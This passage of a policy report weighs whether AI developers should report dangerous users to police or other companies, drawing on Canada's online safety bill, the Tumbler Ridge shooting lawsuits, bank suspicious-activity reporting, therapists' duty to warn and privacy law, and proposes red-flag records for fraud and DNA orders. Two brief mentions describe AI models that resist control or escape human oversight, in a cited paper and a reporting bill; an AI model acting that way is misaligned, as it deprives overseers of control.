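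The guidelines could still change what companies do. They would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone causing death or serious injury. This test is much closer to the one for a bank's suspicious activity report than to OpenAI's standard, because it requires only suspicion of a risk and does not mention imminence. The man with the hunting rifle could easily meet it. The Commission would decide how much of this range to cover, and the bill requires it to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

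British Columbia welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short because it did not require AI companies to report violent content to the police, which the province had asked for after the shooting. Attorney General Niki Sharma said the minister responsible, Marc Miller, had told her that guidelines would set out the companies' responsibilities, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

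On 5 December 2026, the bill was still before a House of Commons committee, which had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill in the form it wants. But the Commission does not exist yet. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, quotes an opposition member who said the government itself estimated it would be 12 to 18 months or more before the Commission could issue guidance. Companies may have no official guidelines until 2028.

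### The case against reporting more

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposed a lower reporting threshold soon after the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argued that it would expose innocent users to police investigations and encourage companies to monitor people more closely. He also doubted that the rule would stay limited to chatbots, since the same reasoning applies to emails, text messages and files stored online. He thought OpenAI should be judged on whether it had a sound process and followed it. He wanted companies to publish their standards and the number of disclosures they make to the police each year.

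Bill C-34 includes much of the disclosure that Geist asked for, but other critics think even this goes too far. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argued in an *Epoch Times* article that the bill's vague duties and heavy fines would push companies to send the police false alarms to be safe. Banks file defensive reports for the same reason. Neilson also expects people to avoid lawful subjects such as terrorism, crime and their own mental health.

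He misreads the bill's crisis provision as a duty to refer conversations, possibly to the police, but it requires the chatbot to direct the user to help. The bill also says companies need not search for harmful content. His point about incentives is stronger. Published totals could pressure a company that reports very few people, and OpenAI already faces 38 lawsuits over one person it did not report. Nobody seems to have sued it for reporting too many people, so its lawyers have little reason to advise restraint.

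Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), the government's review of the bill against the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill affects. If companies routinely pass on private chats, the police could read material they would normally need a judge's permission to see.

Officials in British Columbia reply that companies now make the decision themselves and face no penalty for getting it wrong. The premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's February promises "cold comfort" for the town and said every company should have to meet the same threshold. He has also backed the witnesses who sued in September, and The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that he blamed their suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation. The families have argued, mainly in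 court, that a company that had seen the danger had a duty to act on it.

Their argument also answers part of Geist's objection, because OpenAI's staff had already read the messages, so calling the police would not have required any new monitoring. But a duty that applied only to what staff had read would give other companies a reason to read less. Jung calls it a paradox that a company may carry more liability if it looks for danger than if it never looks.

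Giansante supports a legal duty to report and compares AI companies with banks. But a bank's report goes to a database, where it may sit unread for years, and the customer often suffers nothing. A report that someone may be planning a shooting brings police officers, perhaps armed, to that person's door. If AI companies used the banks' low threshold and sent their suspicions straight to the police, they would do much more harm to innocent people than banks do.

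An outside organization could screen reports before they reach the police, as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children does for online platforms. Giansante notes that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, reportedly discussed something similar with Altman, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and decide whether to involve the police. This would take the decision away from the company without sending every suspicion to the police. But more strangers would read private conversations, most of which are harmless.

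### The therapist's duty to warn

American courts faced a similar question about therapists half a century ago. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who detained the student briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later he killed her.

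In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, such as by warning the victim or calling the police, depending on the case. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Many other states adopted some version of the duty, though some allow warnings but don't require them.

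California's rule for therapists is looser than a strict target-means-timing test because it doesn't require a method or a date. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar view of timing in *Smith v. Jones* (1999), in which a psychiatrist wanted to disclose an accused man's plans to kill sex workers. The court looked for a clear, serious and imminent danger, but said the urgency could relate to some time in the future. By that reading, an attack eight months away might be imminent if the threat were clear enough.

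A therapist knows the patient's name and history, can ask what a remark meant, and can sometimes arrange for the patient to go to hospital, while a company's reviewer has only a transcript and perhaps an email address. A patient who tells a therapist about a plan to kill a named person is far more likely to mean it than a random chatbot user whose messages a filter flags. It seems reasonable to expect a company to act on a serious threat against someone it can identify, as a therapist must, but expecting it to act on every worrying conversation would go well beyond what the law requires of therapists.

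The history of the case also bears on British Columbia's claim about one telephone call, because the Berkeley psychologist did call the police. They had a named suspect and a recent threat, but the call did not save Tarasoff. A referral works only if the police can do something useful with it. In Tumbler Ridge, that would have depended on what the messages said and what the police could lawfully have done about a teenager who had not yet hurt anyone.

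Therapists warned at the time that patients would stop confiding in them. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws. He estimated that mandatory duties raised homicides by about 5 percent, perhaps because dangerous patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. States differ in many other ways, so one study can't settle the matter, and a chatbot is not a therapist. But people use chatbots as diaries, and some write about violence because their own thoughts frighten them. If they stop, a chatbot can't direct them to a crisis service, and the company couldn't detect this loss from its number of referrals.

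## What may companies legally share, and what protects the people they name?

American law gives banks wide permission to warn each other about customers, and it lets communications companies warn the police when someone's life is in danger. Warnings between banks and AI developers have much less legal protection. The person named in any of these warnings has very little legal protection.

### What banks may tell each other

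Suppose the student's bank wants to know what became of the $9,100. It can see that the money went to an account at another bank, but not who withdrew it. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets the two banks share names, account details and suspicions. The Treasury rule, published in eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, requires each bank to send FinCEN a notice and renew it every year. Before sharing anything, the student's bank must also check that the other bank has sent its notice.

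The receiving bank may use the information only to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act. A legal safe harbour protects both banks from being sued for sharing the information or for not telling the student. A bank that skips the notice or the check, or misuses the information, loses this protection.

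The rule mentions only money laundering and terrorism, so many banks were wary of using it for fraud. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN published a fact sheet to reassure them. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that people launder the proceeds of fraud, so suspected fraud is a sign of possible laundering, and a bank doesn't have to trace any laundered money before sharing information. Banks may share information about frauds still in progress and attempts that failed. The U.S. Treasury's examples include security footage, internet addresses and a large transfer to a newly added payee. The student's bank could therefore describe the fourteen deposits, but not the suspicious activity report (SAR) it had filed about them.

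In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent more than 30 years at a federal bank regulator, said that no court had tested the safe harbour, so a judge might not accept FinCEN's interpretation. A later administration could also rewrite the fact sheet. Banks want Congress to add fraud to the statute, which would deal with both problems.

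According to FinCEN, more than 7,200 institutions were registered under section 314(b) in fiscal 2025, but only about 1,690 mentioned it in a SAR. Those mentions appeared in more than 65,480 reports, or 1.4 percent of the year's total. The figures probably understate how much banks share, because a phone call that clears a customer never appears in a SAR. They also predate the fact sheet, so next year's figures should show whether legal doubt was discouraging banks from sharing.

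Section 314(a) lets the police ask thousands of institutions about a suspect through a FinCEN service. Wolters Kluwer's *Regulations to encourage cooperation* explains that the institutions have to look only for current accounts, accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six months. They may not tell anyone else about the request. Agencies made 1,065 requests in fiscal 2025, all but 58 of them about money laundering. Agencies need reasonable suspicion based on credible evidence, a stricter test than a bank has to meet to contact another bank.

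Neither section helps others who observe the gang. Section 314(b) covers only financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes, and associations made up entirely of such institutions. If banks and AI developers set up a joint fraud centre, the banks could not rely on the safe harbour there. The main federal law on bank customers' privacy has an exception for preventing fraud, so the student's bank might still be allowed to warn a chatbot company, but it would have to defend that decision in court if the student sued.

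### What an AI company may tell the police

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing their contents, with some exceptions. The current text, on FindLaw, lets a company disclose them to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

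This is looser than OpenAI's standard of an "imminent and credible" risk. In 2002, Congress removed the word "immediate" and replaced the requirement of a reasonable belief with one of good faith, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2010). A company that honestly thinks a user is likely to attack a school, but has no idea when, can therefore call the police if it believes they need to know now. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the Act did not require OpenAI to know when an attack would happen before contacting the police.

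The exception also doesn't cover fraud, so a developer that watched the gang write its advertisements could not use it. It allows disclosure only to American authorities, because the Act defines a government body as a federal, state or local one. That may be why OpenAI reported the case of the Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which passed it on.

Outside emergencies, a company that wants to share a user's chats mostly needs the user's consent or has to show that it is protecting its own rights or property. Companies try to get consent through their privacy policies, but de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, notes that people often question whether this is legally sufficient. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over a related practice, alleging that outside companies review conversations without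 users' consent (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If a court agrees, developers will find it harder to rely on their privacy policies for consent to share chats.

The Act lets a company give account records, such as names and internet addresses, to any private party. One developer can therefore give another a banned user's email address more easily than it can quote what the user typed, even though the user's words are usually the evidence. The 2015 cybersecurity Act separately protects sharing malicious code, but probably not sharing a scammer's script.

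It isn't clear that the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots. OpenAI cited the Act, among other laws, when it tried to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations sealed in the lawsuits against the company. On 3 December 2026, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She did not rule out that a company could show this in another case, and other judges don't have to follow her ruling.

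A reasonable argument supports her position. Congress wrote the Act for companies that carry messages between other people, while a chatbot user writes to the company's own system. If courts accept that argument, an AI developer could disclose a chat without an emergency. The main limits would be its own privacy policy and state law, and users would have less protection for their chats than for their email.

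### Antitrust and European data protection

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Passing on a warning is not usually a problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Agreeing as a group to refuse a customer is riskier, so it is safer for each company to receive the warning and make its own decision. This matters more for distillation than for scams, because a court would look much harder at a joint decision to cut off a rival than at one to cut off fraudsters. Alibaba, for example, competes with the companies that want to stop it copying their models.

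In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any sharing of personal data. Preventing fraud can count as a "legitimate interest", but the company has to weigh it against the person's rights. Stricter rules apply to data about criminal offences, and companies have to work out whether a suspicion falls under them. Companies must also tell people that they hold data about them, unless doing so would seriously undermine the purpose of holding it.

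The GDPR also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have serious effects on people. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this rule to a German credit-scoring company because banks relied heavily on its scores, even though the banks made the final decisions. By the same reasoning, a developer that sent banks an automatic "misuse score" might count as making the decision to close an account. The customer could then demand human review and contest the decision.

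### Would a duty to report be constitutional?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, not by companies. A developer that chooses to look through chats and call the police generally doesn't violate it. A law that forced developers to do so might, because they would then be searching on the government's behalf.

| Case | What the government required or obtained | Ruling |
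|---|---|---|
| *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) | Banks had to keep customer records and report large transactions | Constitutional |
| *United States v. Miller* (1976) | A customer's cheques and deposit slips, from his bank | Not a search |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Records of a phone's location, from the phone company | A search |
| *United States v. Rosenow* (2022, a federal appeals court) | Platforms had to report any child abuse material they found | Platforms' own searches did not count as the government's |
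| *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) | Two hours of a phone's location history, from Google | A search |

De Mello Barreto lists what persuaded the Court in *Shultz*: the government still needed legal process to see the records that banks kept, the rules covered specific kinds of transactions, and they had a clear link to law enforcement. SARs came later, and investigators read them without going to a judge. Their legality rests mainly on *Miller*, which held that customers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records because they have chosen to reveal their affairs to the bank, a principle known as the third-party doctrine. If examining the student's deposits is not a search, the government can require the bank to examine them.

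In *Rosenow*, which concerns what the law can require when privacy matters, the appeals court wrote that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". Platforms are free not to look for abuse material, so the searches they do make remain private searches.

A law requiring AI developers to report what they had already found would therefore probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge. If it also required them to monitor users, as banks must monitor accounts, it would probably survive only if *Miller* covers conversations with a chatbot.

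In 2025 de Mello Barreto applied three questions from *Carpenter* to AI chats: how revealing the information is, how much of it there is, and whether people can avoid creating it. He thought chats were at least as revealing as location data, and that AI services might soon have a comparable reach. Users' case was weakest on the last question, because they choose to type each message, while a phone reports its location automatically.

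The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has strengthened that weak point. The government argued that people choose to turn on Google's Location History and so give up their privacy in it. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, rejected this. Nearly everything people do on a phone requires them to opt in to something, she wrote, including sending an email. She compared the location data to emails, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably see as their own even though a company stores them. A chat in which someone works through a divorce or an illness looks a lot more like these than like a deposit slip. Daniel Solove, a privacy scholar, concluded that the ruling dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine, in Solove (2026), *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*

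A chatbot message isn't perfectly comparable to Location History. The Court said that people who use Location History don't really want anyone else to see it. A chatbot user does want the company's system to read the message so that it can reply, just as a bank customer wants the bank to read a cheque. Before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, which also consist of words typed to a company's system. Fallon, a lawyer who wrote about both cases, saw that ruling as a sign that some courts still apply the old doctrine aggressively.

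I would be surprised if the bank precedents carried over completely, and lawmakers would be unwise to rely on it.

A court would probably let the government require developers to keep some records, but it could well strike down a law that made them scan every conversation.

A law limited to reporting would still give companies a reason not to look for misuse. De Mello Barreto points out that a company could run its model on the user's device, or use encryption that keeps it from reading the messages. Google did something similar in July 2025, when it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer police requests for that data.

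### What happens to the person they name

Section 314(b) can spread one bank's mistake to others. Suppose the student really was collecting for a ski trip, but the bank suspects otherwise and tells three other banks. FinCEN's fact sheet allows this even if the first bank has no reason to think the student is a customer of the other three. Each of them may use the warning to refuse the student an account, and the safe harbour protects all of them from liability for not telling the student about it, so the student sees only unexplained refusals.

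The rule also requires a bank that comes to suspect a customer because of shared information to file its own SAR. A detective could then find four reports on the student that all depend on the same misreading of the same fourteen deposits. The last three would add almost nothing to the first, but he could reasonably assume that four banks had noticed something separately. He could spot the overlap if the narratives mentioned section 314(b), which is a good reason for banks to mention it every time.

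A referral from an AI company can have more visible consequences, because courts in the United States normally keep their records open. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Corley ordered OpenAI to release most of the shooter's chats on 8 December. She allowed narrow redactions, including of advice on making weapons, but refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor is central to the case. The public has a strong interest in those chats and the user is dead, but someone whom the police investigated and cleared might have just as much trouble keeping their chats private if the matter reached court.

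### When the red flags follow politics

FinCEN can add or withdraw a list of red flags without any new law. In February and July 2024, it published alerts on violence by Israeli settlers in the West Bank. Its list of key terms marks both as rescinded on 29 January 2025, nine days after President Trump took office. When FinCEN rescinds an alert, it tells banks to stop looking for those red flags, but this does not by itself remove the people already named in reports.

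The new administration used the same tool for its own priorities. In November 2025, FinCEN asked money transfer businesses to watch for cross-border payments by people without legal status in the United States, as Orrick's *FinCEN issues alert on cross-border fund transfers for suspicious activity reports* (2025) describes. In June 2026, FinCEN and three banking regulators issued an advisory listing 18 red flags for people who work without authorisation and those who employ them.

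The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity* gives the government's reasons. Employers who hire unauthorised workers can undercut honest competitors, depress wages and evade payroll taxes, and some workers use stolen Social Security numbers. In a typical scheme, a labour broker opens an account for a shell company, the employer pays the company for fictitious services, and the broker pays the workers without withholding tax. Banks reported more than $2.5 billion in suspicious activity tied to such payroll schemes in 2025. The Treasury adds that the wages can help finance cartels.

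The main objection is that the advisory encourages banks to consider whether presenting an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN) instead of a Social Security number is a risk factor. The tax agency issues ITINs to people who owe American tax but can't get a Social Security number, including foreign investors and the families of some visa holders, so an ITIN is evidence that someone has registered to pay tax. Treating it as suspicious could push immigrants towards cash, which is harder for investigators to trace, and would burden many people who are in the country lawfully or don't live there at all.

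The Treasury tells banks to weigh an ITIN alongside everything else they know, and it says brokers may use ITINs to open the shell companies' accounts. But its announcement gives no estimate of how many ITIN customers are connected to such a scheme, and the share is surely tiny. FinCEN had published a notice on payroll tax fraud in construction in August 2023, so banks could already report the shell companies. Much of what the 2026 advisory adds is attention to the workers' immigration status. The November alert has a similar problem, because a clerk at a money transfer counter usually can't see a customer's legal status and may end up guessing from an accent or a foreign passport.

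Conservatives have made the same kind of complaint. In an August 2025 executive order on "fair banking", Trump objected that after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, the federal government had suggested that banks flag payments containing words such as "MAGA". A change of government would affect a list for AI companies even more, because people discuss their politics, religion and immigration problems with chatbots in ways they wouldn't with a bank.

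### Limits, deletion dates and appeals

The most common safeguard is a limit on what shared information can be used for. Section 314(b) has one, but it does little for the student because it lets a bank use the information to close an account. De Mello Barreto suggests a much stricter limit for AI. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon, and companies could not send the government other conversations in bulk. The police could not use what they received for any other purpose, so they would sometimes have to ignore real evidence of a burglary or a fraud. A legislature would be tempted to relax the rule after the first notorious case.

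He also proposes deleting the data after a set period unless a judge orders the company to keep it. Britain already has a shared database of suspected fraudsters whose warnings normally expire after six years. It is run by Cifas, a nonprofit whose members include banks, insurers and phone companies. A member may add someone only if its evidence is clear enough that it could confidently report the person to the police. This standard is much higher than the suspicion that triggers a SAR, which seems right for a list that other companies will act on.

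Audits can catch misuse that nobody knows to complain about. De Mello Barreto suggests independent boards to check whether monitoring has spread beyond its original purpose. The 2015 cybersecurity Act already requires inspectors general to review federal sharing every two years, and most of what the public knows about the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing comes from such reviews. FinCEN publishes how many SARs cite section 314(b) but does not appear to publish how many people lost accounts because of shared information, which is the figure an auditor would need.

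Appeals are harder to combine with secrecy, but some systems allow both. If an American bank refuses someone an account because of a credit bureau's report, it must tell them which bureau, and they can dispute the entry. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. Someone listed by Cifas can see the entry, challenge it with the company that made it, and then usually take the case to an independent ombudsman. American travellers who are repeatedly stopped at airports can ask the Department of Homeland Security to review their records, and it can correct a mistake without telling them what was in the file.

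From July 2027, the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation will let banks form partnerships to share information about risky customers. A bank may not drop a customer solely because of what another member shared, and must first assess the information itself. If the same rule applied to sharing under section 314(b), each of the three banks would have to look at the student's fourteen deposits before refusing an account, and at least one might learn about the ski trip.

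## How should a list of red flags for AI misuse be built?

Each entry on a red-flag list should give an observable fact, the harmless explanations for it, what else must be true before anyone acts, and who needs to be told. Few published proposals for reporting AI dangers include this detail, because most would have developers report on their models rather than their users.

### What the existing proposals would report

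*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an early warning for when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws on its own. The idea comes from the way security researchers tell a software company about a flaw before publishing it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader exchange between developers, governments and outside experts, in which a developer receives information only if it also contributes some. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub that anyone could report to, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year.

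The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would require developers of the riskiest models to report certain events within seven days. The Commerce Department could fine them up to $2 million for each day they failed to report.

Two other proposals are about users. De Mello Barreto wants central reporting of attempted misuse, so that a banned user can't simply move to another developer. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, proposes requiring online companies to report serious threats, modeled on the duty to report child abuse material.

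| Proposal | What a company would send | To whom | Users or models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Evidence that a model has a dangerous ability | A government coordinator, who alerts the agencies that can prepare a defence | Models |
| Kolt and colleagues | Training details, test results, incidents and safeguards | Training details to governments only; the rest also to contributing developers and experts | Mostly models |
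| Croxton and colleagues | Accounts of harm or likely harm, marked as accident or deliberate misuse | A hub at NIST, the US standards agency | Both |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Models that resist control, stolen models, dangerous abilities | The Commerce Department | Models |
| De Mello Barreto | Attempted misuse, especially the catastrophic kind | A central body that warns other developers | Users |
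| *Closing the Reporting Gap* | Serious threats in users' messages | The police | Users |

A developer that caught the gang advertising its nonexistent flat would have nothing to report under Moran's bill. A user would appear in a report only as background, because the developer must name any suspected attacker it knows of. The department may then pass the report to the police. The bill bars governments from using a report to regulate the developer that sent it, and bars courts from admitting it as evidence against that developer. The only protection for the person named is that the report is exempt from public-records laws.

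The sharing centre in the government's AI Action Plan would not fill the gap either because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, it is meant for critical industries that use AI, not for the companies that develop it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends that AI providers voluntarily share signs of unusual activity, as groups of banks share signs of fraud, without revealing commercial secrets. The paper is about AI systems that escape human control, but companies could share signs of scammers in the same way.

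### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They concluded that anyone who designs a reporting system has seven choices to make:

- what the system is for
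- who sends reports and who receives them
- what type of incident it covers
- how close to real harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who may learn the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does with a report

They studied harm that AI systems cause, and they warn that sharing information about misuse may carry its own risks. Several of their findings still apply to red flags.

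A reporting system can help an industry learn or hold companies to account, but it rarely does both, because companies don't volunteer their failures to a body that can fine them. A list meant to catch scammers would therefore work better if regulators couldn't use the reports against the developer whose model the scammers used. Holding that developer to account would need a separate system.

A system that waits for harm also misses most incidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1 percent did major harm. When a developer bans someone halfway through planning a fraud, the case is something like a near miss. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a law on advanced AI that covers incident reporting. But the California and New York laws would cover almost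 none of these cases.

American pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and several government departments, each of which sees some of the harm. The same approach would suit the flat scam, where the evidence is also scattered and no single party knows much. But creating a separate system for each party can lead to too many requirements. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies together have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

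Companies can use vague definitions to avoid reporting. American carmakers avoided handing over documents about defects by denying that the problems were safety-related, and one of them later recalled its cars for those same problems. Some state laws excused companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies kept quiet even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent.

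### What one entry should contain

FinCEN writes its red flags as single sentences that describe what a bank should look for, but not how often the sign gives a false alarm or when to stop relying on it. A better entry would be a record with fixed fields, like the one the hospital sent about the malicious invoice, but with room for human judgement.

Some of the record's fields address past failures. The airport and trafficking lists omitted how often innocent people show the same signs, so each record needs a field for innocent explanations and another for measured precision. The flag for AI-written text was reasonable in 2024 but is nearly worthless now, so each record also needs an expiry date. Banks rarely learn what became of their reports, so the record should specify what the recipient must tell the reporter and by when.

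The two records below are illustrations, and the deadlines in them are suggestions.

| Field | Identity fraud with AI-made documents | Suspicious order for synthetic DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Observable fact | Developer: one account makes identity documents in many names. Platform: an account offers ready-opened bank accounts for sale. Bank: several new accounts share a device and pass on their first deposits within hours. | The supplier can't confirm that the customer belongs to the institution on the order, and the customer won't explain what the material is for. |
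| Who can see it | Each company sees only its own part | The supplier, and the institution if someone asks it |
| Typology | A gang opens accounts in invented names to receive stolen money | Someone poses as a researcher to obtain dangerous material |
| Innocent explanations | A designer's mock-ups; test data for identity-checking software; a family that shares a laptop | A new company; a student ordering for a supervisor; a purchasing agent; a scientist guarding an unpublished idea |
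| Required corroboration | None for extra checks; a sign from a second company before anyone refuses or freezes an account | The institution's answer, through contact details the supplier found for itself, and an expert's view of the order |
| Recipient | FinCEN, through the bank's SAR, and other registered banks; the developer has no equivalent | The FBI |
| Expected action | Ask for better documents, then refuse the account if a second company's sign agrees | Hold the order until somebody has settled who the customer is and what the material is for |
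| Key term | FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD | None |
| Measured precision | Unknown; count how many flagged accounts prove to be in false names | Unknown, and for weapons likely to stay so; count false identities instead |
| Expiry date | One year for signs in documents, three for signs in payments | Two years, or when the federal rules change |
| Feedback owed | Within 90 days: confirmed, cleared or still open | Within days: whether the supplier may ship |

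### The identity fraud record

The corroboration field does the most to reduce false alarms. Suppose a bank opens a million accounts, 500 of them for gangs, and its flag fires on 60 percent of the gang accounts and 0.5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 300 gang accounts and about 5,000 honest ones, so only about 6 percent of the flagged accounts belong to gangs. Suppose the developer also has a sign that appears for 30 percent of the gang accounts and 0.05 percent of the honest ones. If the two signs are independent within each group, 90 gang accounts and two or three honest ones will have both.

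A bank that acted only when both signs were present would almost never be wrong to act, but it would miss 410 of the 500 gang accounts. The record therefore sets a mild response to one sign and a severe one only when a second company agrees. These numbers are invented, but a sign from a second company is still better evidence than a second sign from the same one. Two flags on the same conversation often have the same innocent cause, such as a designer drawing mock identity cards, but that designer is no more likely than anyone else to open an account that empties within hours.

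The companies also need to know that their signs concern the same person. The developer may have only an email address, and the name the bank holds is false. To link the two records, the developer could keep digital fingerprints of the identity documents its model made for the suspect account, and the bank could compare them with the documents applicants upload. The bank would learn nothing else about the conversation. This would not work if the copy had been heavily altered or if the gang ran its own model.

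Online safety specialists seem to want something like this. Those interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) hoped companies would share signals faster. For scams, that sharing might include police, banks, phone companies, platforms and charities. One specialist said many companies were working on the problem, but not together.

### The DNA record and its legal standing

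Laboratories routinely order custom-made DNA from suppliers. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) explains that a supplier screens an order by checking who the customer is and comparing the order with what is known to be dangerous. The record above covers only the customer.

Official documents call for the same kind of judgement. The US health department has screening guidance for nucleic acid suppliers. *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, a page from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, says the federal framework expects suppliers to assess whether a customer is legitimate. The framework also expects them to report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep order records, according to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a summary on an online forum.

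The legal force behind this is weak. The White House published the framework on 29 April 2024 as a condition of federal funding for life-science research, so scientists with federal money may buy only from suppliers that follow it. The framework grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Another order in May 2025 led agencies to start revising or replacing the framework. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* and *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, its page on the health department's guidance, still say an update will follow once the new version is available.

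Suppliers therefore have plenty of advice on screening customers, but those that choose not to screen may lose little more than federally funded business. Experts estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened, according to AEI, and nobody formally checks how well suppliers screen the rest. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials asked Congress in June 2026 to require both screening and record-keeping.

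Compulsory records would matter for the list as well as for security. If a supplier doesn't record which orders it held and why, nobody can fill in the precision field. And a red flag that only some suppliers check mostly protects those suppliers.

### Which threats suit a list?

The four threats in the table differ too much for one method to work for all of them. The base rates are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

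| Threat | Base rate among users | Clarity of signs | Who sees them | Cost of an error | What fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Highest, perhaps one in thousands | Fairly clear in payments, poor in text | Bank, platform, developer, phone company | False alarm: a blocked account. Miss: lost savings | A list of red flags |
| Cyberattack | Low | Very clear for known files, poor for requests for code | Developer, victim's security team | False alarm: a blocked security tester. Miss: anything from a nuisance to a closed hospital | Exact matching for files, a list for techniques |
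| Biological weapons | Extremely low | Poor, since honest scientists do similar work | Developer, DNA supplier, laboratory | False alarm: delayed research. Miss: possibly mass death | Expert review, after matching against known dangers |
| Violence by one person | Extremely low | Poor, since most violent talk leads nowhere | Developer, family, school, police | False alarm: armed police at the door. Miss: several deaths | Case-by-case expert review |

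A list of red flags suits fraud because fraud is common and repetitive, and because it soon becomes clear whether a suspicion was right, as when a victim complains or the customer shows a real passport. The people who maintain the list can use those outcomes to drop bad flags. A wrongly blocked account is a serious nuisance, but the bank can unblock it.

Exact matching is better when the item itself is the evidence, as with a malicious file or a known child abuse image. Kale and colleagues note that AI developers can get fingerprints of known abuse images from bodies such as NCMEC. Once someone has verified a match to a known abuse image, there is no need to weigh innocent explanations. Amazon's million mistaken reports showed why that verification is necessary.

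Biological weapons are so rare that any flag for them will be wrong almost every time. A flag can still be worth having if the response to it is cheap. Suppose a phone call to check a customer costs $50 and an attack would do $10 billion of damage. If the call would stop the attack, it is worth making whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 200 million ($50 divided by $10 billion). The same arithmetic would seem to justify almost any intrusion, including reading every biologist's email, so the record has to fix the response in advance and keep it mild, such as holding an order for two days rather than sending the customer's name to every other supplier.

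Violence by one person is the hardest of the four, because the response that might prevent it is severe. On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to complain that their chatbots ignore "clear red flags". According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), they want a chatbot to enter a crisis mode if a user shows both an interest in firearms and violent or suicidal intent. People would review risky conversations about guns and refer serious threats to the police or mental-health crisis teams. Millions of Americans are interested in firearms, so the firearms condition excludes few people. The proposal's better feature is that help comes first and a person decides whether to involve the police.

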